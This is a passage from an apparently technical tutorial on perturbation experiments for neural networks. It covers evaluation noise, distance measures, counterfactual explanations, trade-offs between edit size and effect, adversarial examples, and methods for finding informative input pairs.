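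Experimenters can avoid this noise altogether if the model gives its answer in the first word and they can read that word's probability directly instead of estimating it from samples. Miller (2024) recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* where it is possible, which it is not for models that reason at length before they answer.

Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word. If an edit to a prompt lowers the probability of answering "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer at zero temperature changes from always "yes" to always "no", so a 2-point effect looks like a 100-point effect. An edit that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55 would appear to have no effect at zero temperature.

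### One input or the average of many

A general claim covers a population of inputs, so its noise comes from the choice of reference inputs as well as from variation between runs on the same two inputs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation between runs *prediction noise* and variation from the choice of questions *data noise*. Running each input more times reduces only the prediction noise, while using more inputs reduces both. In an example from Miller, each answer is scored right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question six times instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by five ninths, but even unlimited repetition can cut it by only two thirds.

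To estimate an average effect, the experimenter should calculate the effect for each input and then average them. This removes much of the variation between inputs, because a prompt that usually leads to refusal will often do so both before and after the edit. Wang shows that on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, the gap between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores which answers belong to the same problem. With pairing and several answers per problem, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough. The same arithmetic applies to two versions of each input.

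The inputs also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 prompts provide less information than 300 unrelated prompts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, together with all their paraphrases, to estimate uncertainty. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

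An average effect can be precise without describing any of the inputs. In Klimasauskas's software example, the same change in price had an effect of −0.05 for a learner and +0.10 for a buyer with a real application. If there are two learners for every buyer with a real application, the average effect is (−0.05 − 0.05 + 0.10) / 3 = 0, although the price affects everyone. A seller interested only in average willingness could use that figure, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that price has no effect on buyers.

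Reporting how much the effects vary between inputs reveals such cancellation, but noise also makes the measured effects vary. Noise inflates the average absolute effect too. If an edit does nothing to behaviours that occur half the time, the average absolute difference between two sets of 30 runs is still about 10 points. The experimenter therefore has to compare the observed spread with the spread that noise alone would produce. In this example, noise gives a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a standard deviation of 40 would mean that the effects themselves differ between inputs.

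The number of runs needed per input depends on whether the claim is about the average effect or about a particular input. Running 300 prompts once in each version can give a good estimate of the average effect, but almost no reliable information about the effect on any one prompt.

### Distances between inputs

The perturbation size also depends on the choice of measure. The table lists the common ones, with the edits that each makes small.

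| Measure | Calculation | Small edits |
|---|---|---|
| Count of changed features | Number of entries that differ | Few entries change, by any amount |
| L1 norm | Sum of the absolute changes | The total change is small |
| L2 norm (Euclidean distance) | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | No entry changes much and the total is modest |
| Maximum norm | Largest absolute change | Any number of entries change, each by a little |
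| Scaled L1 distance | L1, with each change divided by the feature's usual variation | Changes are small for the features concerned |
| Edit distance | Fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions between two texts | Few characters or words change |
| Embedding distance | Distance between the embeddings of two words or texts | The replacement has a similar use or meaning |
| Perceptual distance | Difference between a trained image network's activations for two images | The images share visual features |
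| Latent distance | Distance between the codes from which a generative model produces two images | A short step in the model's code produces the change |

The same edits can rank differently under these measures. Suppose one edit raises a single feature by 3 and another raises nine features by 0.5 each. The first edit is smaller by count (1 against 9) and L1 (3 against 4.5), but larger by L2 (3 against 1.5) and the maximum norm (3 against 0.5).

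Explanations are generally easier for people to understand when few features change. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) sets a limit of two changed features, on psychological grounds. In earlier work, Smyth and Keane had found that in 95 per cent of the datasets they examined, fewer than 1 per cent of the counterfactuals already in the data met this limit. However, counting the changed features ignores how far each one moves, so raising an income by £1 counts the same as raising it by £100,000.

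The norms have a problem with units. If one feature is income in pounds and another is age in years, an extra £50 of income counts for more than an extra 40 years of age. Experimenters therefore rescale the features first. Smyth and Keane divide by the standard deviation and use the L2 norm. Wachter and colleagues instead used L1 and divided each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance of the records from their own median:

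d(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / MADᵢ

The MAD is much less sensitive to extreme records than the standard deviation. Take five incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £200,000. The median is £30,000 and the distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £5,000 and £170,000, so the MAD is £5,000. The standard deviation is about £69,000, almost entirely because of the £200,000 income. A rise of £10,000 is therefore 2 MADs but only 0.14 standard deviations. However, if more than half of the records share one value, as often happens with yes-or-no features, the MAD is zero and the experimenter needs another scale for that feature.

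### Numerical size and meaning in text and images

"The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one letter, so their edit distance is 1, but they have opposite meanings. In a reverse example from Amara and colleagues, "After dinner, they are not hungry" and "After dinner, none of them is hungry" are four word edits apart but mean nearly the same thing.

Embedding distance is supposed to follow meaning more closely. Text can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, so *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) makes a small edit by replacing a *token*, a word or part of a word, with its nearest neighbour in an embedding. Amara and colleagues describe setting a maximum distance for small changes in meaning and a minimum distance for large ones. They warn that the choice of limits is subjective, that researchers should justify it before picking the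 replacement words, and that it is unclear which embedding to use. Words with opposite meanings can also be close together in an embedding because people use them in similar sentences.

Some recent studies of language models set rules for how an input may be edited instead of measuring the distance between the two inputs. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) studies conversations in which a user gives a wrong detail and later corrects it. It creates the wrong detail by replacing one value in an otherwise unchanged sentence, and it limits the change in length. Changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends" is not allowed because it adds information. These rules keep the edit small, but they don't limit how much the meaning changes, since replacing "48" with "96" doubles the number without changing the length.

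Karvonen and colleagues describe an edit by what it is meant to change, for example changing an athlete to a musician. Another experimenter can make the same change with different words, and if the effect appears again, it probably does not depend on the exact wording. But the description does not include the size of the perturbation, so readers cannot use it to compare two edits numerically.

Images have the same problem on a larger scale. In a scanned prescription of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white, blackening four white pixels could add a decimal point and turn 15 mg into 1.5 mg. This edit has an L1 size of 4 and an L2 size of 2. Changing the brightness of all 10,000 pixels by 0.03 would be hard to notice, but it has an L1 size of 300 and an L2 size of 3. The edit that changes the dose is therefore the smaller one under both norms. Under the maximum norm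 it is the larger one, with a size of 1 compared with 0.03.

The maximum norm fails on other edits. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting them sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The edit has the largest possible size by every norm in the table, but a person would see the same stripes.

A perceptual distance should do better on the stripes, because the activations of a trained image network depend more on patterns than on individual pixels. The distance may still be small for the decimal point, since almost all of the page is unchanged. Perceptual similarity measures whether two images look alike, and images that look alike can have different consequences for a patient.

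Latent distance measures the change in an image as the distance between two latent codes, the short lists of numbers from which a generative model produces images. A short step in the code might add a smile to a face, which changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. The distance depends on the generative model, and steps of equal length can change the image by very different amounts. A step can also change several attributes together, which makes it a confounded edit. If the model can't reproduce the original photograph exactly, the experimenter should use the model's unedited reproduction as the reference input, so that the measured effect doesn't include reproduction errors.

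### Plausibility

None of these distances measures whether the perturbed input could occur, because that depends on the population the inputs come from. In the example of the function that ignores its second input, the two inputs were always equal in the data. The L1 distance from (1, 1) to (1, 0) is only 1, but (1, 0) never occurs, while (0, 0) is at a distance of 2 and occurs half the time.

Smyth and Keane give the example of an explanation that a house would sell for more if it had 2.32 bedrooms. This is a very small edit to a two-bedroom house, but no such house exists. They list plausibility separately from similarity and from having few changes, and they build their counterfactuals from values that appear in real records.

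That rules out 2.32 bedrooms but not a house with one bedroom and six bathrooms, since each value may come from a different real house. The experiments test plausibility only indirectly, by measuring how close each counterfactual is to the original record, relative to the distance between the two real records that served as its template. A short distance makes a strange combination less likely but cannot exclude it, as the input (1, 0) shows.

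A more direct check is to measure how far the perturbed input is from the nearest real records, or to estimate its probability with a model of the population. These checks require enough records, and they may reject an input only because it is rare. For text, the probability a language model assigns to a sentence indicates whether the sentence is fluent, but a fluent prompt may still be one that no user would send. People who know the application can judge such cases, but they can't review thousands of them.

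Implausible inputs also make the effect size harder to interpret. Amara and colleagues warn that when an experimenter deletes a word to test whether it matters, the output may change because the shortened sentence is odd rather than because the word was important.

How strictly to judge an input's plausibility depends on where the network will be used. A misspelt word is plausible in a chat message but much less so in a published statute. The inputs to a public chatbot also include whatever attackers type, so an auditor concerned with security cannot dismiss a strange string of characters just because ordinary users would never send it.

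## Why do a large effect and a small perturbation pull against each other?

An experimenter who can measure an edit's size and effect still has to decide which edits to look for. The most useful edits are small and have a large effect, but they are uncommon.

A small edit leaves few possible causes. If two loan applications differ only in the stated income, the income must have caused the difference in the score. If they also differ in expenses and the rent-or-own entry, the cause could be any one, any two or all three of the entries, which makes seven possibilities. With ten changed entries, there are 1,023.

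A large effect is easier to distinguish from noise. From the reference input (0.5, 1, 0), raising a by 0.5 moves the scorer's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it by 0.05 moves it only to 0.525. If these were a language model's refusal rates, the 95 per cent interval for a measured rise of the larger size would exclude zero after about 32 runs of each prompt. The smaller rise would need about 3,100. Large effects are also more likely to matter in practice, since few people would change how they use a model because its refusal rate rose by 2.5 percentage points.

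The two aims conflict because small edits usually have small effects. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, note that larger perturbations of an image affect the network more on average. They conclude that the interesting perturbations are small ones with a large effect or large ones with a small effect.

Some functions strictly limit how much an edit of a given size can change their output. The scorer's logit, for example, never changes by more than 2.29 times the L2 size of the edit, whichever features the edit changes. The largest ratio of output change to edit size is the function's *Lipschitz constant*. If a network's Lipschitz constant is low, no small edit has a large effect on its output, but if it is high, such edits may exist, though perhaps only near some inputs.

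### Three formulations

An experimenter can turn the conflict into a definite problem in three ways:

- **Size budget:** find the largest effect, m(x′) − m(x), among edits with d(x, x′) ≤ B.
- **Required effect:** find the smallest d(x, x′) among edits with an effect of at least T.
- **Size penalty:** find the edit with the largest value of m(x′) − m(x) − λ d(x, x′).

A limit on size suits a security tester who assumes that an attacker can alter each pixel only slightly. If a rejected applicant wants to know the smallest change that would secure the loan, the required effect is fixed instead. The size penalty is convenient because it gives an algorithm a single number to maximise, but somebody has to choose λ, the amount of effect that justifies one more unit of size.

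The scorer's logit is 2a − b + 0.5c, which is simple enough to find the best edit by hand. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the output measure is the logit. If only one feature may move, raising a is best and adds 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the budget limits the L2 norm, the best edit moves each feature in proportion to its coefficient and adds 0.5 × √(2² + 1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.15. If the budget limits the maximum norm, every feature can move by the full 0.5, which adds 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.75.

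| What the budget limits | Best edit to a, b and c | Largest change in the logit | Smallest size that adds 1 to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in a single feature | +0.5, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| L2 norm | +0.44, −0.22, +0.11 | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| Maximum norm | +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | 1.75 | 0.29 |

The last column gives the solution to the required-effect problem for an effect of 1. The maximum norm allows the largest effect, but its best edit changes every feature, so the result does not show which features the scorer uses.

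In this example, raising a by s adds 2s to the effect and λs to the size penalty. With λ = 1.9, a larger edit is always better and the search never stops, while with λ = 2.1 the best choice is to make no edit. The best edit has a moderate size only if each further increase adds less to the effect or more to the penalty than the last.

### Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's objective

The objective that Wachter and colleagues used in 2017 has diminishing gains. Their method looks for the perturbed input x′ that minimises

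λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the network's output and y′ is the output the experimenter wants. The weight λ multiplies the squared distance from the target instead of the size of the edit. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem, increase λ and solve it again until the output is close enough to y′. The formula therefore looks like a penalty, but the procedure approximates the smallest edit that reaches a required effect.

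For the scorer, with a target logit of 1, a starting logit of 0 and the L1 distance, the best edit raises a by 0.5 − 1/(8λ). With λ = 1 that is 0.375, which brings the logit only to 0.75. The logit reaches 0.975 with λ = 10 and 0.9975 with λ = 100. As λ grows, the edit approaches 0.5, the answer in the first row of the table. Below λ = 0.25, the best edit is zero.

Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar method to find adversarial examples. They could not find exactly the smallest change to an input that would give it a chosen label, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for that label, and searched for a weight at which the label changed. They point out that this would find the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), but gives only an approximation for neural networks.

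Whether the smallest edit is sensible depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues first ran their law-school example with squared Euclidean distance and no scaling. For one student with an average grade of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they looked for the smallest change that would bring the prediction down to the average. The method returned a grade of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a change to an impossible grade counted as small. After they scaled each feature by its usual variation, the method returned a grade of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

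### From the scorer to a network

In a network, a feature's worth can vary from one input to another. The network's *gradient* at a given input is the list of slopes that show how fast the output measure changes as each feature changes. For a small edit, the effect is roughly the sum of each feature's slope multiplied by its change. The scorer's gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) everywhere, so the table above also gives approximate answers for a network at any input where it has the same gradient.

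How far an input can move before the approximation fails depends on the network. Many networks use *ReLU* units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise output the input unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use this to estimate how small an edit can flip a label. If the score is positive for one label and negative for the other, an edit can flip the label when its L2 length is slightly more than the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the gradient, provided that the edited input stays within the region. A small edit can therefore flip the label if the score is near zero or the gradient is steep.

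An edit that leaves the region can even have the opposite effect. Suppose a network computes the scorer's logit and then subtracts 4 × max(0, a − 0.7). At (0.5, 1, 0) the gradient is still (2, −1, 0.5), so raising a by 0.5 should add 1. Instead, the logit rises by 0.4 until a reaches 0.7, then falls with a slope of −2, and at a = 1 it is 0.2 below its starting value. With a budget of 0.5 and one feature allowed to move, the best edit is now to lower b, which adds 0.5, even though the gradient at the reference input is largest for a.

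The approximation also fails where the output is nearly flat. If the logit is 4, the slope of the probability with respect to a is only 0.035, so the approximation gives a drop of about 0.07 when a is lowered by 2. The actual drop is 0.48, because the logit falls to 0. Gradients also describe arbitrarily small changes, which are impossible for a yes-or-no entry or a word.

### The Pareto front

An experimenter can consider all budgets instead of choosing one. The *Pareto front* is the set of edits for which no other edit has both a larger effect and a smaller size. For the scorer, lowering b by 1 is not on the front under the L1 distance, because raising a by 0.6 is a smaller edit with a larger effect on the logit. The front consists of the edits that raise only a.

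The output measure changes the shape of the front. As an example, we use the reference input (0, 4, 0), where the logit is −4, and measure the probability. For simplicity, we assume a can rise only in whole steps.

| Increase in a | Logit | Probability | Effect | Effect divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0 | – |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
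| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

Every row is on the front, because each larger edit has a larger effect. But the size penalty can never select an increase of 1 or 2. Making no edit scores best when λ is above 0.29, an increase of 3 scores best between 0.10 and 0.29, and an increase of 4 scores best below 0.10. On a graph of effect against size, the points for 1 and 2 lie below the straight line from 0 to 3, and a weighted sum never picks a point that lies below a line between two others. Yet a rejected applicant would want to know about the increase of 2, because it is the smallest that brings the probability to 0.5. Setting a budget of 2 finds it, and so does requiring an effect of 0.4.

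Dividing the effect by the size of the edit does not settle which size to use, although it seems to avoid the choice of a weight. In the table, the ratio is highest for an increase of 3. If the output measure is the logit, the ratio is 2 for every increase, so it cannot be used to choose between them. From the original reference input, where the probability starts at 0.50, the ratio is highest for the smallest edits. It is 0.50 for an increase of 0.05 and 0.46 for an increase of 0.5, but detecting the effect would take about 3,100 runs for the first and 32 for the second.

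The experimenter has to choose the perturbation size using criteria other than the trade-off between size and effect, such as how many changes a reader can follow or how large an effect would change a decision.

### Replacing the weights

Two lines of work moved away from weighted sums for these reasons. In *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020) argued that nobody can sensibly balance the weights in advance, and that a weighted sum may reduce many reasonable answers to a single arbitrary one. Their program scores each candidate on four separate objectives: how far its prediction is from the desired range, how far it is from the reference input, how many features it changes, and how far it is from the nearest real record. It evolves a population of candidates over many generations and returns the ones that no other candidate beats on all four.

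Dandl and colleagues tried their method on a German credit dataset, using a support vector machine, a classifier that is not a neural network. The reference input was a 22-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months. The model gave her a 0.41 probability of being a good risk. The program returned 136 edited applications, of which 82 reached the target of at least 0.5. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86 per cent also reduced the amount. Dandl and colleagues suggest that when otherwise different counterfactuals change the same feature, users can have more confidence that it matters. A set is also more likely to include a change the person can make, whereas a single answer might be impossible to act on, such as reducing her number of pregnancies.

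All 82 counterfactuals belong to one applicant, and the model was right only 64 per cent of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence about other applicants and even weaker evidence about who repays.

Later work kept the separate objectives. In *counterfactuals* (2023), Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues rebuilt the method as part of an R package and stressed that users can weigh the objectives after seeing the results. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) plots three-dimensional fronts for image edits, so readers can pick a point and see the corresponding image. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) uses the four objectives as a baseline for predictions about business processes. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*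 (2025) deals with counterfactuals that should hold across several models, and *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) proposes another evolutionary search.

People who can rank their objectives can use a simpler method, described in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021). They optimise the most important objective first, then optimise the next one while allowing the first to get only slightly worse. This method needs no weights, but it requires solving a new problem for each objective.

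Fong and Vedaldi had earlier searched for the part of an image that a network needs. Their method blurred everything outside a mask and chose the mask that maximised the network's score minus penalties for the mask's area and roughness. Fong and colleagues rejected this approach in 2019 because score, area and roughness have no common unit. Different weights on the penalties give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

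They fixed the area instead. For each of several areas, from 5 to 80 per cent of the image, they searched for the smooth mask that gave the highest score. They then took the smallest area whose score was at least as high as the original image's, and called the result an *extremal perturbation*. They therefore solved the size-budget problem repeatedly and used the results to answer the required-effect problem. Their method still uses a weight to enforce the area, but they set it as high as the arithmetic allows, so its exact value hardly affects the mask.

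For a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15 per cent of the image sharp gave a higher score than the whole image did. Fong and colleagues also found that revealing more of an image consistently raised the score in 98.45 per cent of the images, up to the area of the extremal perturbation. They read an extremal mask as proof that no smaller mask would be enough, but that holds only for masks as smooth as theirs, and only if the search found the best mask of each size. They restrict the search to smooth masks because an unrestricted search for large effects tends to find adversarial patterns.

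### Tiny edits with huge effects

A successful search for small edits with large effects often finds these adversarial patterns. Simple arithmetic shows how they can exist. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and each pixel has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in the logit. Changing one pixel from black (0) to white (1) moves the logit by 0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.03, each in the direction that raises the logit, moves it by 3, enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.95. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the logit typically moves by about 0.03. Petersen and Zech give the general version of this argument and identify the large number of inputs as a possible cause of adversarial examples.

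Szegedy and colleagues observed the same contrast on images of handwritten digits. Edits with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the classifier was still 51 per cent accurate.

Researchers disagree about what such an edit reveals. Some think the network's response is an artefact of inputs it never had to handle. Wachter and colleagues suggest that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they warn that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close. Other researchers think the edit changes a real feature that helps predict the label in ordinary images but that people do not notice or use. This explanation fits Browne and Swift's view that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ only in whether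 the change means anything to people.

The pair alone cannot establish whether a small edit flips the label through an artefact or a genuine clue. Let u be the shape of an object and v a faint pattern in the image. The true label depends on whether u is 1 or −1, and the network predicts it from the sign of the score 0.05u + v. Suppose first that v is 0 in every real image. The network is then always right, but lowering v by 0.2 in an image with u = 1 takes the score from 0.05 to −0.15 and flips the predicted label. This is an artefact, because the data never include any variation in v that would test the network's response to it. Petersen and Zech construct a similar classifier, which is correct on all the data and still has adversarial examples close by. Now suppose that v is 0.1 in real images with u = 1 and −0.1 in the others. Lowering v by 0.2 takes the score from 0.15 to −0.05 and also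 flips the predicted label, but here v is a genuine clue, and the edit gives it the value it has in the other class.

To tell these cases apart, the experimenter must check whether v predicts the label in fresh images. A weaker test is to show the edited images to another network, which should not share the sensitivity if it were an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one small network fooled a smaller one 20 per cent of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as strong never fooled the smaller network, and noise more than four times as strong fooled it only 5 per cent of the time. Examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 7 per cent of the time. Some examples also fooled networks trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that these blind spots are not just a product of one network or one training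 set. This is evidence against the crudest version of the artefact reading but not against every version, since similar training may leave the same directions untested in different networks.

Two very similar inputs may also get different labels simply because the network has misclassified one of them. If the network's boundary between two labels is slightly misplaced, ordinary inputs near the boundary will get the wrong label, and some of them will be very close to inputs that get the right one. Petersen and Zech show that this can happen even when the data cover every possible input.

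The explanation affects which general claim the pair can support. If the edited image could not occur naturally, the pair is poor evidence about ordinary photographs, though it still matters for security. If v is a genuine clue, the pair may be the first sign of a feature the network relies on all the time.

### Edits that erase the reference input

At the other extreme, an edit can be so large that nothing of the reference input is left. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) studies this with random noise, added mainly to the network's internal activations but also to the input for comparison. With a little noise, the outcome depends on the image. At one level of internal noise, a network still labelled a typical picture of a horse correctly, but on many runs it labelled an unusual one as a bird or an aeroplane. *APEX* defines an image's *escape noise* as the lowest noise level at which the network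 gives its original label in no more than half of the runs. This is another case of the smallest edit that reaches a required effect.

With enough noise, the label hardly depends on the image. Ren and colleagues compared the distributions of labels that different images produced, and found that the divergence between them fell almost to zero, whether the noise was in the input or the activations. Noise in the input has this effect because it almost erases the picture. They clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, so at a standard deviation of 10, a light pixel with a value of 0.8 turns pure white 49 per cent of the time and pure black 47 per cent of the time. For a dark pixel with a value of 0.2, the two figures are swapped.

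An effect size measured this way is misleading. Suppose the noise always brings the probability of "horse" to 0.1. An image that started at 0.9 then shows an effect of −0.8, and one that started at 0.3 shows an effect of −0.2, only because their starting values differ. The same thing happens when an experimenter rewrites a whole prompt, because the new output depends on the new prompt and the original prompt affects the result only through the output that is subtracted.

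Large noise can still reveal something about the network itself. In these experiments, internal noise helped expose a *backdoor*, which an attacker creates by training the network to give a chosen label whenever a trigger appears. In networks with a backdoor, most runs under internal noise ended in the attacker's label even without the trigger, while in other networks the predictions stayed spread over many classes. The pattern was weaker in a vision transformer, where the predictions partly spread out again at higher noise levels. Input noise tended to collapse the predictions onto one dominant class and did not expose the backdoor, so this test would not have worked for an experimenter who can edit only inputs.

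### Large edits with no effect

A large edit that leaves the output unchanged is useful evidence for an *invariance claim*, the claim that edits of a named kind change the output by less than a stated amount over a named population. A small edit with no effect is weak evidence, since most small edits do little. If replacing an applicant's name, address and date of birth leaves the credit score unchanged, that is much stronger evidence. Similarly, blurring about 85 per cent of the porcupine picture did not lower the network's score, which suggests that the network did not need the detail in the blurred part of this image.

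But a missing effect has several possible explanations. Effects can cancel, as when raising the scorer's a by 0.5 and its b by 1 leaves the logit unchanged. Making each change separately would show that both features matter. A smaller edit can also have an effect that a larger one lacks. In the network that subtracts 4 × max(0, a − 0.7), raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 changes nothing, but stopping at 0.7 adds 0.4. Testing several sizes would reveal this. The output measure may also be nearly flat, as the probability is when the logit is 4 or more. Measuring the logit instead would then make the change visible.

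Noise can also hide a large effect, so failing to detect an effect doesn't show that it is small. If a model refuses in 15 of 30 runs both before and after an edit, the measured effect is zero, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −25 to 25 percentage points. To support a claim that the edit moves the rate by less than 10 points, the experimenter would need at least 193 runs of each version, even if the two measured rates were identical.

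A search for the smallest edit cannot establish invariance. If the search returns an edit that leaves race unchanged, as it sometimes did in the law-school example, that may only mean that a smaller edit to other inputs reached the target. To test whether race matters, the experimenter has to change it. Wachter and colleagues contrast their approach with a fairness criterion by Kusner and colleagues, which is an invariance claim because it requires that the decision would stay the same if the same person had a different race or sex.

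A proof can sometimes replace the experiment. Petersen and Zech prove that if an input's score has the correct sign and is at least s away from zero, and the Lipschitz constant is L, no edit smaller than s/L can flip the label. For the scorer at a logit of 3, this means that no L2 edit smaller than 3/2.29 = 1.31 can flip the label, including edits nobody has tried. A useful value of L is hard to find for deep networks. The simple bound that Petersen and Zech derive from the sizes of the weights grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it may guarantee invariance only to edits too small to be interesting. Bounds that apply only near a given input can be much tighter.

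## How are informative pairs found?

For the three-input scorer, a little algebra gives the best edit for any budget. A large network is too complicated for that, so experimenters have to search by editing inputs by hand, looking for real inputs that are nearly alike, or running a search algorithm. These methods differ in what access to the network they need, how much work they take, and how easily people can turn the resulting pair into a general claim.

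### Editing by hand

The simplest method is for a person to change an input, look at the new output and decide what to try next. This requires only the ability to run the network. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a browser tool for doing this with image classifiers. The user starts from a three-dimensional scene containing a dog or a vehicle and moves sliders that control more than 20 properties, such as the camera angle, lighting, background and texture, while the predictions update. Because the scene is synthetic, the user can change the background without altering the dog, which is difficult in a photograph.

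Perturber can show two networks side by side, such as a standard classifier and one that has had *adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. When a user removes the dog's texture, the standard network labels the smooth figure a piggy bank, while the adversarially trained one labels it a Siberian husky. Users can also change the dog's shape and texture to a cat's separately, whereas swapping in a photograph of a cat would change both at once. Changing only the texture made the standard network predict a cat breed, but changing only the shape did not.

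Five machine-learning researchers tried the tool, most of them for about an hour. Three were surprised by how sensitive the adversarially trained network was to geometric changes such as zooming and rotation, and two noticed that it was sensitive to the background. One researcher expected a network trained on stylised pictures to be more sensitive to blur than the standard one, but in the scene he tried it was not.

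Sietzen and colleagues then tested two of these suggestions on a different type of network. On real photographs with backgrounds chosen to mislead, the adversarially trained version was right 12.3 per cent of the time and the standard version 22.3 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. This supports the suggestion about backgrounds, but adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images too, so the background may not explain the whole gap. Comparing each network's accuracy before and after the change of background would separate these two explanations. To test the suggestion about rotation, they rendered four objects from several angles and measured how much the leading logits changed. For three of the objects, the logits changed considerably more in the adversarially trained network.

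The main drawback of editing by hand is the time it takes a person, though it is faster than writing a script for each idea, which takes several hours according to the experts who advised on Perturber. Hand editing suits the early stage of an investigation, when nobody yet knows which factor to vary, and the resulting hypotheses are easy to describe because a person chose the edit.

### Pairs that already exist in the data

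A dataset may already contain two similar inputs with different predictions. The closest record of a different class is called a *nearest unlike neighbour*. Finding one requires only the records and their classes, and both inputs are plausible because both are real. The drawback is that two real records usually differ in many features, so the pair doesn't show which difference mattered. Smyth and Keane, who found that natural pairs with at most two differences are rare, use the few that exist as templates:

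1. Collect pairs of records that belong to different classes and differ in no more than two features.
2. For a new record, find a pair whose first member has the same class and resembles it closely.
3. Copy the new record, but replace the one or two differing features with the values from the pair's second member.
4. Run the classifier on the result and keep it if the prediction matches the second member's class.

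Suppose two loan applicants are alike except that one rents and the other owns a home, and the bank's model accepts only the owner. For a third applicant who resembles the renter, the method changes "rents" to "owns" and checks whether the model now accepts the applicant. If the model still rejects the applicant, the method takes values from other accepted applicants or uses another pair as a template.

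On average across ten datasets, trying many templates instead of one nearly doubled the share of records for which the method found a counterfactual. With enough templates, that share exceeded 80 per cent in every dataset. The classifier was a set of decision trees, but the method needs only predictions, so it would work the same way on a neural network. Its results tend to support claims about combinations of values that real people have. They can also leave much of the input untested. On a credit dataset, the method only ever changed a quarter of the features.

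*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. Given an image, the method finds the closest one in a set of positive images. A separate tool, ReX, has already marked some pixels of that positive image as the explanation of its label, and the method moves pixels of the first image towards those values. ReX processes the positive images only once for each classifier, not for every search. Copying pixels is riskier than copying an entry on a form, because two scans may not line up and the result could show anatomy that no patient has.

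### Following the gradient

A gradient search works on the raw numbers of the input. It calculates the gradient, moves the input a small step in the most favourable direction, and recalculates. It stops when it achieves the required effect, reaches the size limit, or finds no direction that helps.

Calculating the slopes normally requires access to the weights. Without them, the experimenter can estimate each slope by raising and lowering one number at a time, as Klimasauskas did, but a single step for an image of 10,000 pixels takes 20,000 runs. Even with the weights, the calculation is slower than a simple run. In Perturber, the first step of the gradient search takes about 10 seconds on a powerful home computer, while the other sliders respond at once. The experimenter must also repeat the whole search for each new reference input.

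Gradient search finds small edits with large effects that no person would think to try, but people have trouble describing these edits. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) observe in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that pixel-level edits usually look like random or faintly textured noise and seldom lead to an understandable insight about the network. A pair that differs by such an edit mainly supports a claim about how small an edit can be and still change the output.

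One remedy is to restrict the search. *PACE* (2026) searches only among inputs that satisfy rules about the domain and limits how many features may change. For example, a rule could forbid lowering a person's age. *PACE* needs only predictions from the model, but someone has to write or obtain the rules.

### Searching with a generative model

For images, nobody can write down rules that separate plausible pictures from implausible ones, so researchers let a generative model do that work. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) generalises Wachter and colleagues' objective to cover both raw and generative search. The search looks for the z′ that minimises

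loss(f(g(z′)), y′) + λ · penalty(g(z′))

where f is the network under test, y′ is the desired output and the penalty covers size or other unwanted properties. The perturbed input is g(z′). If g simply returns z′, this is a search over the raw input. If g is a generative model that turns short codes into images, the search moves through the codes, and every candidate is an image the model can produce. The experimenter therefore needs a good generative model of the population as well as the network's gradients.

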